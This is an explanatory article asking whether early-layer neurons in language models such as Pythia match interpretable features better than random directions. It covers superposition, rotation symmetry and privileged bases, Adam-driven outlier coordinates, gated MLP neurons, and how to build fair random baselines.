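# Do early-layer neurons in language models match interpretable features better than random directions do?

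## The question and the terms it needs

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, and interpretability research tries to find out what those numbers represent. The smallest unit researchers could hope to interpret is a neuron, a single number that a layer computes afresh for each piece of text. Its value might rise on plural nouns, for example, or on French. Many researchers find that single neurons respond to too many unrelated things to interpret, so they study weighted combinations of neurons instead. Researchers can measure whether single neurons are still easier to interpret than combinations drawn at random. The early layers are a hard test because neurons there seem to respond to an especially confusing mix of things.

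In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that respond to particular word pairs. One example is neuron 111 in layer 1 of Pythia-70M, a small model from the openly released Pythia family. The model has six layers, numbered from 0, so layer 1 is the second. The neuron fires (takes a high value) on "factors" when the word before it is "prime". It also fires at the end of "International Coven". Over 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of its 20 strongest responses were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe".

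A neuron that responds to "prime factors" and to other text isn't a prime-factors detector, but it might still mean more than an arbitrary mixture of neurons. Layer 1 has 2,048 neurons. We can make a mixture by multiplying each neuron's value by a random weight and adding up the results. The sum also varies with the text, and it will respond to "prime factors" a little because the phrase changes the values of many neurons at once. Repeating this with new weights gives 2,048 mixtures, as many as there are neurons. The neurons' axes are meaningful if the best neuron picks out "prime factors" clearly better than the best mixture does, and arbitrary if the best mixture does just as well.

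### One token through one layer

Pythia, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer. It first splits text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often one token, but "Harvard" without a space before it becomes "Har" and "vard". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the next steps, illustrated here with the phrase "social security".

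At the token "security" the model looks up an embedding, a learned vector for that token with 512 entries in Pythia-70M. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Attention then moves information between positions: it reads the residual streams of earlier tokens, weighs them and adds a combination to the stream at "security", which now holds a trace of "social". The other half of the layer, the MLP (or feed-forward part), works on each position alone. If x is the vector it reads, then, leaving out some constants,

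MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(wᵢ · x) vᵢ

The index i identifies a neuron. The dot product wᵢ · x multiplies each of the neuron's input weights by the matching entry of x and adds up the results, so it is large when x resembles the pattern in wᵢ. The nonlinearity f barely changes large positive numbers and maps most negative ones to nearly zero. Its output, f(wᵢ · x), is the neuron's activation. The model multiplies each neuron's fixed output vector vᵢ by its activation, sums the results, and adds the total to the residual stream.

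A single neuron can detect a word pair this way. Suppose x contains one reading that equals 1 when the previous token is "social" and another that equals 1 when the current token is "security". A neuron that adds the two, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero gives 1 for "social security" and 0 for either word alone. In Pythia, layer 1 is the first layer where a neuron could respond to a pair, because attention and the MLP run in parallel and the layer 0 MLP receives only the current token.

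Ferrando and colleagues and Gurnee and colleagues both use "neuron" only for values after the nonlinearity. Residual coordinates are the entries of the residual stream. But de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, measure residual coordinates and call them neurons too. The difference matters because the nonlinearity acts on neurons one at a time, which is a reason to expect features to align with them. It doesn't act on residual coordinates this way.

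### Directions and rotations

In this example, a layer has only three neurons, and each responds to one word pair. The native column below lists their activations, and the rotated column describes the same three points using different axes.

| Input | Native axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| "prime factors" | (5, 0, 0) | (3, −4, 0) |
| "social security" | (0, 5, 0) | (4, 3, 0) |
| "high school" | (0, 0, 5) | (0, 0, 5) |

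A direction is a list of weights, one per coordinate, that turns each input into a single number. The direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) adds 0.6 times the first neuron's value to 0.8 times the second's, which gives 3 for "prime factors", 4 for "social security" and 0 for "high school". A neuron is also a direction, with weight 1 on one coordinate and 0 on the others. A basis is a set of axes that can describe every point in the space, and the native basis is the one the model uses.

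A rotation replaces all the axes at once with new ones that are still perpendicular and of length 1. Here the new axes are (0.6, 0.8, 0), (−0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Every distance stays the same, so "prime factors" and "social security" are √50 apart in both columns. No information is lost, because the rotation can be reversed. But the rotation changes how much one can learn from reading a single axis alone. For example, the first axis now responds to two word pairs instead of one.

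A random rotation chooses new axes at random, so each new axis mixes all the neurons. This obscures individual neurons only slightly when there are three, but with 2,048, each neuron has a typical weight of 1/√2048, or about 0.02, on a new axis. An activation of 5 then contributes only about 0.1, which is added to the contributions of every other active neuron. The mixing loses something only if the features lay along the neurons before the rotation. If they pointed in arbitrary directions, a random rotation would on average make no difference, so it can be used to test whether features align with neurons. As de Varda and colleagues point out, methods that depend only on distances between points cannot detect this alignment, so the comparison has to be made axis by axis.

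### Features, polysemanticity and superposition

The word "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition*: any function of the input, a property that humans can understand, or a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They leaned towards the last and admitted that it is slightly circular. It would be more circular in a comparison of neurons with random directions, because it uses neurons to define the features that neurons are supposed to match. The comparison needs properties that a person can state and label without looking at the model, such as "plural noun" or "the second word of 'prime factors'". It therefore leaves out any feature that nobody has thought of.

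A neuron that responds to exactly one feature is monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated features, like neuron 111, is polysemantic. Superposition, a proposed explanation for polysemantic neurons, means that a layer represents more features than it has coordinates by giving them overlapping directions. In one of the toy models that Elhage and colleagues trained, five features shared two coordinates by pointing to the corners of a pentagon, but only when each feature was rarely active. The overlap causes interference, which means that reading one feature also picks up a little of its neighbours. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a stored feature as useful to the extent that its value can still be read back despite this interference.

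Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, because when there are more features than neurons, some neurons must represent several features. But polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition. The rotated column of the table has three features and three coordinates, so nothing is in superposition, yet two of the axes respond to two word pairs each. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also cites work in which polysemantic neurons arose although there were enough neurons for all the features. Superposition is much harder to show than polysemanticity, because it requires counting the features in a whole layer rather than studying a single neuron.

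### Why early layers are a separate case

The early layers, roughly the first quarter of a model, are closest to the input tokens, which don't always match words or meanings. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes early neurons that seem to compensate for this. One fires on "ing" when the previous token is "Trend", which amounts to recognising "Trending". Three others fire on the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans. These neurons came from models with a special nonlinearity designed to make neurons easier to interpret. The same team had tried hard to interpret early MLP neurons in ordinary models and made almost no progress.

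*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) has since provided causal evidence for this repair work. Busigin and Pinter took words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token, split them in two, and checked how closely the model's late-layer state matched its state for the intact word. The model recovered "poor" from "po" and "or", but not "error" from "err" and "or". Both splits end in "or", so the difference must come from the first piece. Copying the output of layer 1's attention from the successful run into the failed one closed 53% of the gap. For pairs that share the first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed 1% and copying the output of layer 1's MLP closed 53%. So attention brings in the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the local one. Across twelve models, this process took place in the first 6–30% of layers. Because the experiment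 swapped whole MLP outputs, it doesn't show whether single neurons inside the MLP line up with single words.

Closeness to the tokens also affects what counts as one feature. A neuron that fires on "bank" for both lenders and rivers may simply track a spelling, but it looks polysemantic to someone who labels by meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared MLP activations for the same word in different senses with activations for different words in the same sense. Their index of how far word form outweighs meaning fell from 0.74 to 0.29 through the layers of GPT-2, where 1 would mean that form accounts for all the overlap. Some early polysemanticity is therefore an artefact of labelling. This does not explain neuron 111, because "prime factors" and "International Coven" have no word in common.

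A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and even the small fraction that are meaningful would far outnumber the few thousand neurons in a layer. Gurnee and colleagues argue that word pairs are unusually easy to pack together because only one pair can end at any given token. A neuron shared by "social security" and "prime factors" never has to represent both at once. They found three neurons in one layer that all fire on "social security" and on plenty of other text, but whose sum separates that phrase almost perfectly from everything else they looked at. From such evidence they described early layers as holding many features in superposition, and they suggested that the first 25% of MLP layers do this substantially more than the rest. The evidence for the 25% figure is indirect. Those layers show a pattern of large input weights and strongly negative biases that an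 idealised model of superposition predicts, but they acknowledge that something else could produce it.

Early neurons can still match a feature better than random directions do when the feature is spread over several of them. If a feature's direction is an equal mix of three neurons out of 2,048, each of the three has an overlap of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with it. The closest of 2,048 randomly rotated axes would typically have an overlap of about 0.08. Overlap is not the same as accuracy on real text, but the advantage of single neurons depends on how many neurons a feature is spread over. It is large for a handful of neurons and would almost disappear for several hundred.

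### Three separate claims

"Neurons match interpretable features" can mean that a neuron carries more information about a feature than a random direction does, that the neuron represents only that feature, or that the model uses the neuron when it acts on the feature. These claims are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence.

Suppose that, of 1,000 snippets of text, 100 end in "prime factors" and another 100 in "International Coven", and that a neuron fires only on those 200. Used to detect "prime factors", the neuron catches every case and is right half the time when it fires. A mixture that carries no information about the phrase would be right one time in ten. The neuron therefore has a large advantage over chance mixtures, even though it stands for more than one feature. Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in layers 1 to 4 of the 16-layer Pythia-1B, where the best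 neurons identified word pairs better than the best axes of a random basis, even though neurons of this type also fired on unrelated phrases. De Varda and colleagues make the general point that an axis can be special without being monosemantic.

The hardest of these to establish is that a neuron stands for only one feature, because that means ruling out every rare thing the neuron might also respond to. Looking at the strongest responses is not enough. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) documented neurons in an earlier language model that appeared to encode a single simple concept but encoded something far more complex. That study concerned the final layer, but anyone who saw only the top 20 examples for neuron 111 would conclude that it responds to German words.

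Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that the information one can read from neurons is not the same as the information the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues saw the same gap when they found neurons that track a person's gender or occupation, but switching off any one of them barely affected the model's answers about those facts. Perhaps an earlier layer had already computed the fact, or other neurons compensated for the one switched off.

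Sets of neurons have done better. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They ranked neurons by estimated effect on the choice, kept the top ones and replaced all other neurons' activations with averages. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved the model's preference almost completely. They searched the whole model, not early layers specifically, and a result for 200 neurons together does not establish how much any one of them matters alone.

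## Which activations to test, and why their axes might be special

A tester could read activations at any of four places in and around a layer and compare the coordinates there with random directions. The sizes below are for Pythia-70M, the model from the "prime factors" example.

| Activation | Coordinates | How the model produces it | Nonlinearity on each coordinate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 512 | Looks up the token's learned vector | No |
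| Residual stream | 512 | Adds every earlier layer's output to the embedding | No |
| MLP hidden activations (the neurons) | 2,048 | Computes f(wᵢ · x) for each neuron i | Yes |
| MLP output | 512 | Adds up the vectors vᵢ, weighted by the activations | No |

The hidden activations and the MLP output are easy to confuse. The output contains no information that the hidden activations lack, but each of its 512 coordinates sums contributions from all 2,048 neurons, so testing output coordinates does not test individual neurons. The choice also affects how many coordinates researchers need to trace a behaviour through the model. The last column of the table matters most, because there is a general argument that the axes are arbitrary without a nonlinearity.

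### Why linear maps leave the axes arbitrary

Suppose a model writes a vector r, and reads it again, only by multiplying with matrices of weights. If W is a matrix that reads r, the next step receives Wr. Now take any rotation Q. Its transpose Qᵀ undoes it, so QᵀQ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. We can build a second model by multiplying every matrix that writes r by Q, so that the vector becomes Qr, and by replacing W with WQᵀ. The next step then receives

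(WQᵀ)(Qr) = W(QᵀQ)r = Wr

which is what it received before. For example, let r be (5, 0) and let the reading weights be (2, 1), which gives 10. The rotation used earlier, with new axes (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), turns r into (3, −4) and the reading weights into (2, −1). The result is 6 + 4, again 10.

The two models give the same output for every text, so their errors on the training data are identical and give no reason to expect one model rather than the other. But if the first coordinate of r tracked plural nouns in one model, a random Q would spread that feature over all the coordinates in the other. With nothing to make one Q more likely than another, a coordinate should match features no better than a random direction does. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) makes this argument for word embeddings, with any invertible matrix in place of the rotation.

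Many matrices read from or write to the residual stream, so the rotation has to change them all together. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, states that every matrix that reads the stream takes a Qᵀ on its input side, and every matrix that writes to it takes a Q on its output side, in all layers. This includes the embedding table and the final matrix that turns the stream into predictions. Embeddings, MLP outputs and the residual stream share one set of axes, and the argument covers all three.

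Normalization complicates this. Before a layer reads the stream, the model rescales it to a standard size, commonly with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. A rotation keeps the vector's length, so it can come before or after this division with the same result. But RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale, and that step depends on the axes. For models that keep these scales, *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) proves exact symmetry only for reordering coordinates and flipping their signs. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the mean of the entries. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this treats the direction (1, 1, …, 1) differently from every other.

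*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that both complications can be removed by multiplying the learned scales into the weight matrix that follows and the mean subtraction into the matrices that come before. This leaves a plain RMSNorm, which gives the same result whether a rotation is applied before or after it. *QuaRot* (2024) uses this property to rotate the weights of trained language models so that they are easier to compress to 4-bit numbers. The rotation itself doesn't change the models' outputs.

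### How a nonlinearity breaks the symmetry

The argument fails for the MLP's hidden activations, because the function f acts on each of them separately. The simplest such function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. If two neurons have the values (5, −5) for one input and (10, −10) for another before ReLU, their values after it are (5, 0) and (10, 0), which still differ. Applying the same rotation as before ahead of the ReLU changes the initial values to (−1, −7) and (−2, −14), and ReLU turns both into (0, 0). No choice of later weights can compensate for the rotation, because the two inputs now give identical values.

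Some changes of coordinates before ReLU can be undone after it without changing the result. Swapping the two neurons turns (5, −5) into (−5, 5), ReLU gives (0, 5), and swapping back restores (5, 0). Doubling the values first and halving them afterwards also works. Flipping the signs doesn't, because ReLU turns (−5, 5) into (0, 5), and flipping back gives (0, −5). In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) proved that the only invertible linear maps a later linear map can compensate for are reorderings of the neurons combined with positive rescalings. Without a nonlinearity, a later linear map could compensate for any invertible linear map. Language models mostly use smooth relatives of ReLU. For GELU, one of the most common, *Relative Representations* (2024) gives the same kind of limit, reordering combined with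 rescaling.

Godfrey and colleagues also tested this on a small image classifier. They changed the coordinates just before a ReLU, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the later layers for as long as the original training. Accuracy fell much less after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation.

A basis is privileged when the architecture or training makes its axes special. Elhage and colleagues use the term to distinguish neurons from other coordinates. In their view, MLP neurons have a privileged basis and the residual stream doesn't.

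### Special axes need not carry features

A privileged basis makes it possible for features to line up with neurons, but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose two neurons have the values (3, 4) for "prime factors" and (4, 3) for "social security." ReLU doesn't change these values because they are all positive. The next layer can then pick out "prime factors" with the weights (−3/7, 4/7), which give 1 for that phrase and 0 for the other, even though both neurons respond to both phrases.

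According to Elhage and colleagues, the nonlinearity encourages features to align with neurons, while superposition discourages this alignment. They also allow for partial alignment, in which each feature uses only a few neurons. Alignment should be weakest in the early layers if they hold more features in superposition than later layers, as Gurnee and colleagues suggested.

Image models provide some evidence that the first pressure is real. Godfrey and colleagues used network dissection, which counts how many of a layer's units match a concept from a fixed list. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the count fell as they rotated the units away from the native basis. When they trained a version without the ReLU at the end of each block, the count didn't fall. In ConvNeXt, which also has no nonlinearity at the end of each block, it rose. We would expect this pattern from the symmetry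 argument, though the two models without the nonlinearity had far fewer matching units before any rotation.

The same paper has evidence that the alignment is incomplete. Godfrey and colleagues joined the first part of one small image network to the last part of another started from different random weights. A connecting layer that could use any linear map kept nearly all the accuracy. One limited to reordering and rescaling the neurons lost noticeably more, though less than about 10 percentage points at all but one layer. Reordering and rescaling would have been enough if both networks had represented the same features with one neuron each.

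### Oversized coordinates in the residual stream

A few of the residual stream's coordinates are far larger than the rest, whereas arbitrary axes should give all coordinates roughly the same scale. *BERT Busters* (2021) documented such outliers in six models of the BERT family and in four other transformers, including GPT-2. Disabling them could badly disrupt a model's performance, even though it changed less than 0.0001% of the model's parameters. The paper attributed the outliers to large scales and biases in the normalization steps.

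Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 residual coordinates. They counted values above 6 or below −6 as outliers. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates produced at least one outlier over about 131,000 tokens, and the number grew from the early layers to the later ones.

For a measure without an arbitrary threshold they used kurtosis, which is large when a few entries of a vector dwarf the rest. For a single token's vector, with entries xⱼ and mean μ,

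kurtosis = average of (xⱼ − μ)⁴ / [average of (xⱼ − μ)²]²

A vector with only one nonzero entry out of 1,280 would have a kurtosis of nearly 1,280. If features point in random directions, the entries behave like draws from a normal distribution, whose kurtosis is 3. A kurtosis well above 3 therefore indicates a privileged basis, though a value of 3 doesn't rule one out, since the features' own values could be normally distributed. The model's residual stream had a kurtosis far above 3, and randomly rotating the same activations reduced it to almost exactly 3.

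Elhage and colleagues first suspected that LayerNorm caused the outliers, since it is the only step in the model that depends on the residual axes. To remove that dependence, they trained a model using RMSNorm with a single learned scale for all coordinates. This model performed as well as the original, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

Elhage and colleagues next considered numerical precision as an explanation. Computers make larger rounding errors when they add large and small values together, so a model might benefit from keeping large values in separate coordinates. To test this, they rotated every matrix of the trained RMSNorm model, as in the symmetry argument. The loss (the model's prediction error) was about 3.02, and the rotation raised it by a tiny amount, much less than the variation between training runs with different random starts.

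Rounding could still matter during training, so they also trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. One used the same rotation everywhere, so all layers shared a basis different from the stream's. The other used a separate rotation at each point where a layer read from or wrote to the stream. Both learned as well as the original, and in both the stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. But in the model with the shared rotation, the oversized coordinates reappeared in the layers' shared basis. In the model with independent rotations, only small traces remained, mostly in the early layers. The outliers thus appeared along the axes in which the model stores its weights, and they were large only when many layers used the same axes.

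### The case against Adam

These results led Elhage and colleagues to suspect the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss changes fastest. Rotating the coordinates rotates the gradient and the step together, so the axes don't matter. Adam, the usual choice for language models, keeps two running averages for each weight: m, of its gradient, and v, of its squared gradient. It then changes the weight by

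−η · m / (√v + ε)

where η sets the step size and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On the first step, m/√v is 1 or −1 for every weight with a nonzero gradient. With a gradient of (5, 0), Adam therefore moves along (1, 0), leaving out η and the minus sign. In the rotated coordinates the same gradient is (3, −4), and Adam moves along (1, −1). Translated back, that is (1.4, 0.2), a different direction. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) confirms that the axes matter to Adam's success: some random rotations of the weights made it train worse, while other rotations did no harm or even helped.

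Elhage and colleagues had arrived at Adam by ruling out other explanations and didn't claim to have proved it. Caples and Neuhaus (2024) tested it directly in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with gradient descent plus momentum, which averages recent gradients but treats all directions alike. They reported that excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3, so that the benchmark is 0) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. The comparison is fair in that both models reached the same loss, though gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps. They concluded that Adam is the primary cause but left open exactly how it produces the large coordinates.

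*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that raising Adam's ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ slowed the growth of kurtosis in models with 130 million parameters. A larger ε makes Adam's denominator more similar across weights, which brings Adam closer to gradient descent. This suggests that Adam's per-weight scaling helps make the axes special.

Later experiments with larger models show that Adam isn't the only cause. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained versions of GPT-2 with about 130 million parameters and averaged the kurtosis over all layers. One of their optimizers runs Adam's calculations in a randomly rotated basis, so the division no longer happens along the model's own axes.

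| Optimizer | Learned scales in normalization | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | One per coordinate (RMSNorm) | 230.4 |
| Adam | One shared scale | 140.0 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | One shared scale | 5.0 |
| Gradient descent without momentum | One shared scale | 3.2 |
| Adam in a rotated basis | One shared scale | 3.0 |
| Adam in a rotated basis | One per coordinate (RMSNorm) | 380.9 |

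With ordinary Adam, a shared scale reduces the outliers but doesn't remove them, which fits the earlier finding that normalization alone doesn't cause them. But in the last row, separate scales bring the outliers back even though Adam can't favour the native axes. All the models in the table also used attention modified so that it can ignore every token. Without that change, kurtosis rose to 323 even with rotated Adam and a shared scale. In their longer training runs, Kaul and colleagues found that the outliers left in such models were mostly on the first token.

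Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion using a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They replaced Adam with Muon, an optimizer that adjusts a whole weight matrix at once instead of rescaling each entry, but outliers remained. The outliers disappeared only when they also gave the normalization a single scale and added a learned matrix to mix the coordinates of the embeddings, which were still trained with Adam. Excess kurtosis was then 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 for the standard model. The average score on ten benchmarks was almost the same, 41.4 compared with 41.5, so the model can work well without the oversized coordinates.

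An oversized coordinate also doesn't have to represent a feature. *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) tested the largest coordinate in a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer. Deleting it wherever attention reads it raised perplexity (lower means better text prediction) from 15.66 to 448.70, while replacing it with its average over the tokens raised perplexity only to 16.89. A feature has to vary with the text, but attention depends heavily on this coordinate being large and hardly at all on how it varies.

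The kurtosis results thus show that training can make the residual axes special, but not that the axes match anything a person could name. De Varda and colleagues measured that separately. The effect could occur in most current models. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists the 28 highest-scoring language models of the time, and every disclosed optimizer was a variant of Adam or Muon. The Muon models still used Adam to train at least the bias terms. A tester therefore can't assume that residual coordinates are as arbitrary as random directions, even though the architecture alone would suggest they are.

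### Gated neurons have two signs

Most current open models, including the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, use a gated MLP, in which each neuron reads the residual stream twice. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, work out what this means for testing neurons. If x is the vector that the MLP reads, neuron i computes

gᵢ = W_gate⁽ⁱ⁾ · x  and  uᵢ = W_up⁽ⁱ⁾ · x

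and its activation is aᵢ = σ(gᵢ)uᵢ. The function σ is again a smooth relative of ReLU, so the gate gᵢ decides whether the neuron is on, and uᵢ sets its size and sign. Everything still happens one coordinate at a time, so the axes remain privileged.

An ordinary neuron with a ReLU-like nonlinearity can't have an activation far below zero, but a gated neuron can. If the gate g is 4, the activation is about 20 when u is 5 and about −20 when u is −5. If g is −4, the activation is close to zero whatever the sign of u. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the strong activations they examined were positive about as often as negative, and that nearly all had a positive gate.

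A neuron's strongly negative activations occur on different inputs from its strongly positive ones and push the residual stream in the opposite direction. Suppose a neuron has the value 20 on "prime factors", −20 on "social security" and about 0 on everything else. It looks polysemantic as a single unit, but its positive and negative halves each respond to one phrase. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat every gated neuron as two features, one for each sign.

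Each half also has its own read direction, the pattern in x to which it responds. For large positive g, σ(g) is nearly equal to g, so the activation is close to the product gu. Elementary algebra turns the product into a difference of squares:

gu = ¼[(u + g)² − (u − g)²]

The first square depends on the dot product of x with W_up + W_gate, and the second on its dot product with W_up − W_gate. The activation is strongly positive when the first dot product is large in magnitude and the second is small, and strongly negative in the opposite case. When the gate is open and u is negative, the second dot product is negative, so the input that makes the activation strongly negative points along W_gate − W_up. The two directions are perpendicular if W_up and W_gate have equal lengths, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found that they are approximately perpendicular.

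They derive the same directions from the gradient of the activation, which shows how a small change in x would affect it. For an open gate this is approximately

∇a ≈ u W_gate + g W_up

When u and g are about equal, the gradient points along W_up + W_gate, and when u is about −g, it points along W_up − W_gate. If one is much larger than the other, the gradient is closer to one of the two weight vectors, so the rule also depends on the relative sizes of u and g in practice. Shabalin and Piotrowski checked this on the strong activations of 300 neurons from layers 15, 20 and 22 of Gemma 3 4B, and the average directions roughly matched. That model has 34 layers, so the check included none of its early ones. The formula justifies splitting by sign at any depth, but the simple read directions still need checking in the first layers.

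Which half of a gated neuron's activations counts as positive is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of both its W_up weights and its output vector reverses the activation without changing the model's output. A tester who looks only at the highest activations would therefore miss half of what the neuron does, and an accident of training would determine which half. Splitting also doubles the number of candidates, from 10,240 neurons per layer in Gemma 3 4B to 20,480 signed halves. A random mixture of gated neurons can also take both signs, so it needs the same split.

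## How to build a fair random baseline

Researchers first compared units with random directions in image models, and found no difference. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the held-out images that most activated single units in the high layers of image classifiers. The images for each unit shared a visible property, such as a round lower stroke in handwritten digits. The top images for random directions looked just as coherent. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the space as a whole, rather than its individual axes, carries meaning.

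Their evidence was a judgement by eye about a few top images per direction, and they acknowledged that this leaves a unit's behaviour on other images unexplained. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the judgement with a count. They assembled images in which 1,197 concepts were already labelled, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit they marked the places where its value was in its top 0.5%, and compared the marked area with the area of each concept:

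score = area in both / area in either

A unit counted as a detector of its best concept if the score exceeded 0.04. This is a low threshold. If a unit marks 100 pixels, the concept covers 100 and they share 8, the score is 8/192, or about 0.042, which just passes. The layer's result was the number of different concepts its units detected.

Bau and colleagues used a random rotation to test whether training lines up concepts with individual units. If most directions happen to pick out a concept, the rotation should change which concepts the axes detect but not how many. If training has lined up concepts with units, the number should fall. They rotated the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier they had trained to recognise scenes, and the number of detected concepts fell by 80%.

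A rotation loses no information, so the layer was still as useful for recognising scenes. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, also tested whether a network can learn from rotated units. With the lower layers frozen and the upper ones retrained, accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. The researchers also repeated the full rotation ten times on two versions of AlexNet, and the number of detected concepts dropped in both.

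One of their examples helps explain the earlier result. The top images for the best rotated "head" axis looked highly consistent, but over the whole dataset that axis matched heads less well than the best single unit did.

The 80% figure applies to a late layer of an image model, and the same method would be harder to use near the input. When people rated the method's labels for interpretable units, they accepted 71% in AlexNet's last convolutional layer but only 37% in its first. Bau and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the method having too few colours and textures to describe most first-layer units. The early layers of a language model would pose a similar problem if the features tested were all about meaning and the neurons responded to pieces of words.

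### What each baseline controls for

A random rotation is one of several possible baselines, and they differ in what they keep from the real layer.

| Baseline | How to make it | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Single random directions | Draw random weights and scale them to length 1 | The activations |
| Full random rotation | Draw as many perpendicular directions as there are neurons | The activations, with all distances and information |
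| Partial rotation | Turn the native axes only part of the way | The same, plus some of each neuron |
| Covariance-matched directions | Draw directions that favour the dimensions in which activations vary most | The activations and their uneven spread |
| New read weights | Replace the neurons' input weights with random ones and apply the nonlinearity | The layer's input and its nonlinearity |
| Principal or independent components | Fit new axes to the activations | The activations, but the axes are no longer random |
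| Shuffled labels | Reassign the feature labels to texts at random | The neurons and the frequency of each label |

Independently drawn random directions are enough to measure how well a typical mixture of neurons matches a feature. In a space with thousands of dimensions, they are almost perpendicular to each other, so each behaves much like one axis of a rotated set. A full rotation of the neuron axes matters when the score describes the whole set, like the number of detected concepts, because it covers exactly the space the neurons cover. Independently drawn directions could overlap and miss part of that space. To make every rotation equally likely, Bau and colleagues filled a matrix with normally distributed random numbers and made its columns perpendicular one after another.

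Partial rotations show how much the neurons can be mixed before they stop matching features. A rotation in many dimensions turns separate planes, each by its own angle. A partial rotation multiplies all the angles by a fraction α, so α = 0 leaves the neurons unchanged and α = 1 is the full rotation. In AlexNet, the number of detected concepts fell as α rose. The amount of mixing isn't proportional to α, however. The angles of a large random rotation are spread almost evenly between −180° and 180°, so on average each new axis has an overlap of about sin(πα)/(πα) with the neuron it started from, which is 0.98 at α = 0.1 and 0.64 at α = 0.5. Because the axes change so little at small α, a nearly constant score over the first few steps is no evidence that the axes are arbitrary.

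Activations also vary far more in some dimensions than in others, a problem that covariance-matched directions address. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports an average cosine similarity of about 0.42 between pairs of GPT-2 activations, measured from a fixed reference point. The average would be 1 if all the vectors had the same direction and 0 if they had no preferred direction.

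Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, showed that a random baseline that ignores the covariance of real activations can create a false anomaly. Earlier work had used a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct activations as combinations of a few learned directions. The reconstruction errors disturbed GPT-2's predictions far more than random changes of the same size did, which looked like a defect of the method. Those random changes were equally likely to point in any direction. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two random vectors with the covariance of real activations. In layer 6 of 12, these changes disturbed the predictions about as much as the errors did, though the agreement varied from layer to layer.

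They also found a flaw in an earlier covariance-matched baseline. It moved each activation towards a random point, which partly erased the original activation, and this erasure has a strong effect of its own. Their experiments measured how sensitive the predictions are, not how interpretable the directions are, but both kinds of comparison need a baseline that differs from the real case only in the property being tested.

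Giving random directions the same covariance as the activations doesn't always make them a better baseline for reading features. Suppose the activations have a variance of 9 in one dimension and 1 in another. Along an ordinary random direction, the first dimension typically contributes 9 times as much variance as the second. A covariance-matched direction also tends to weight the first dimension more heavily, which raises the ratio to 81. Such directions do well on features in the high-variance dimensions but barely detect features in the others.

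Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses perpendicular axes along which the activations vary most. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for axes along which the distribution of activations is far from bell-shaped. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used 150 directions each from PCA, ICA and random sampling, and ICA was the strongest of these alternatives to the paper's autoencoder. A baseline fitted to the activations is usually harder to beat than a random one, so neurons could match features better than random directions do and still do worse than PCA or ICA.

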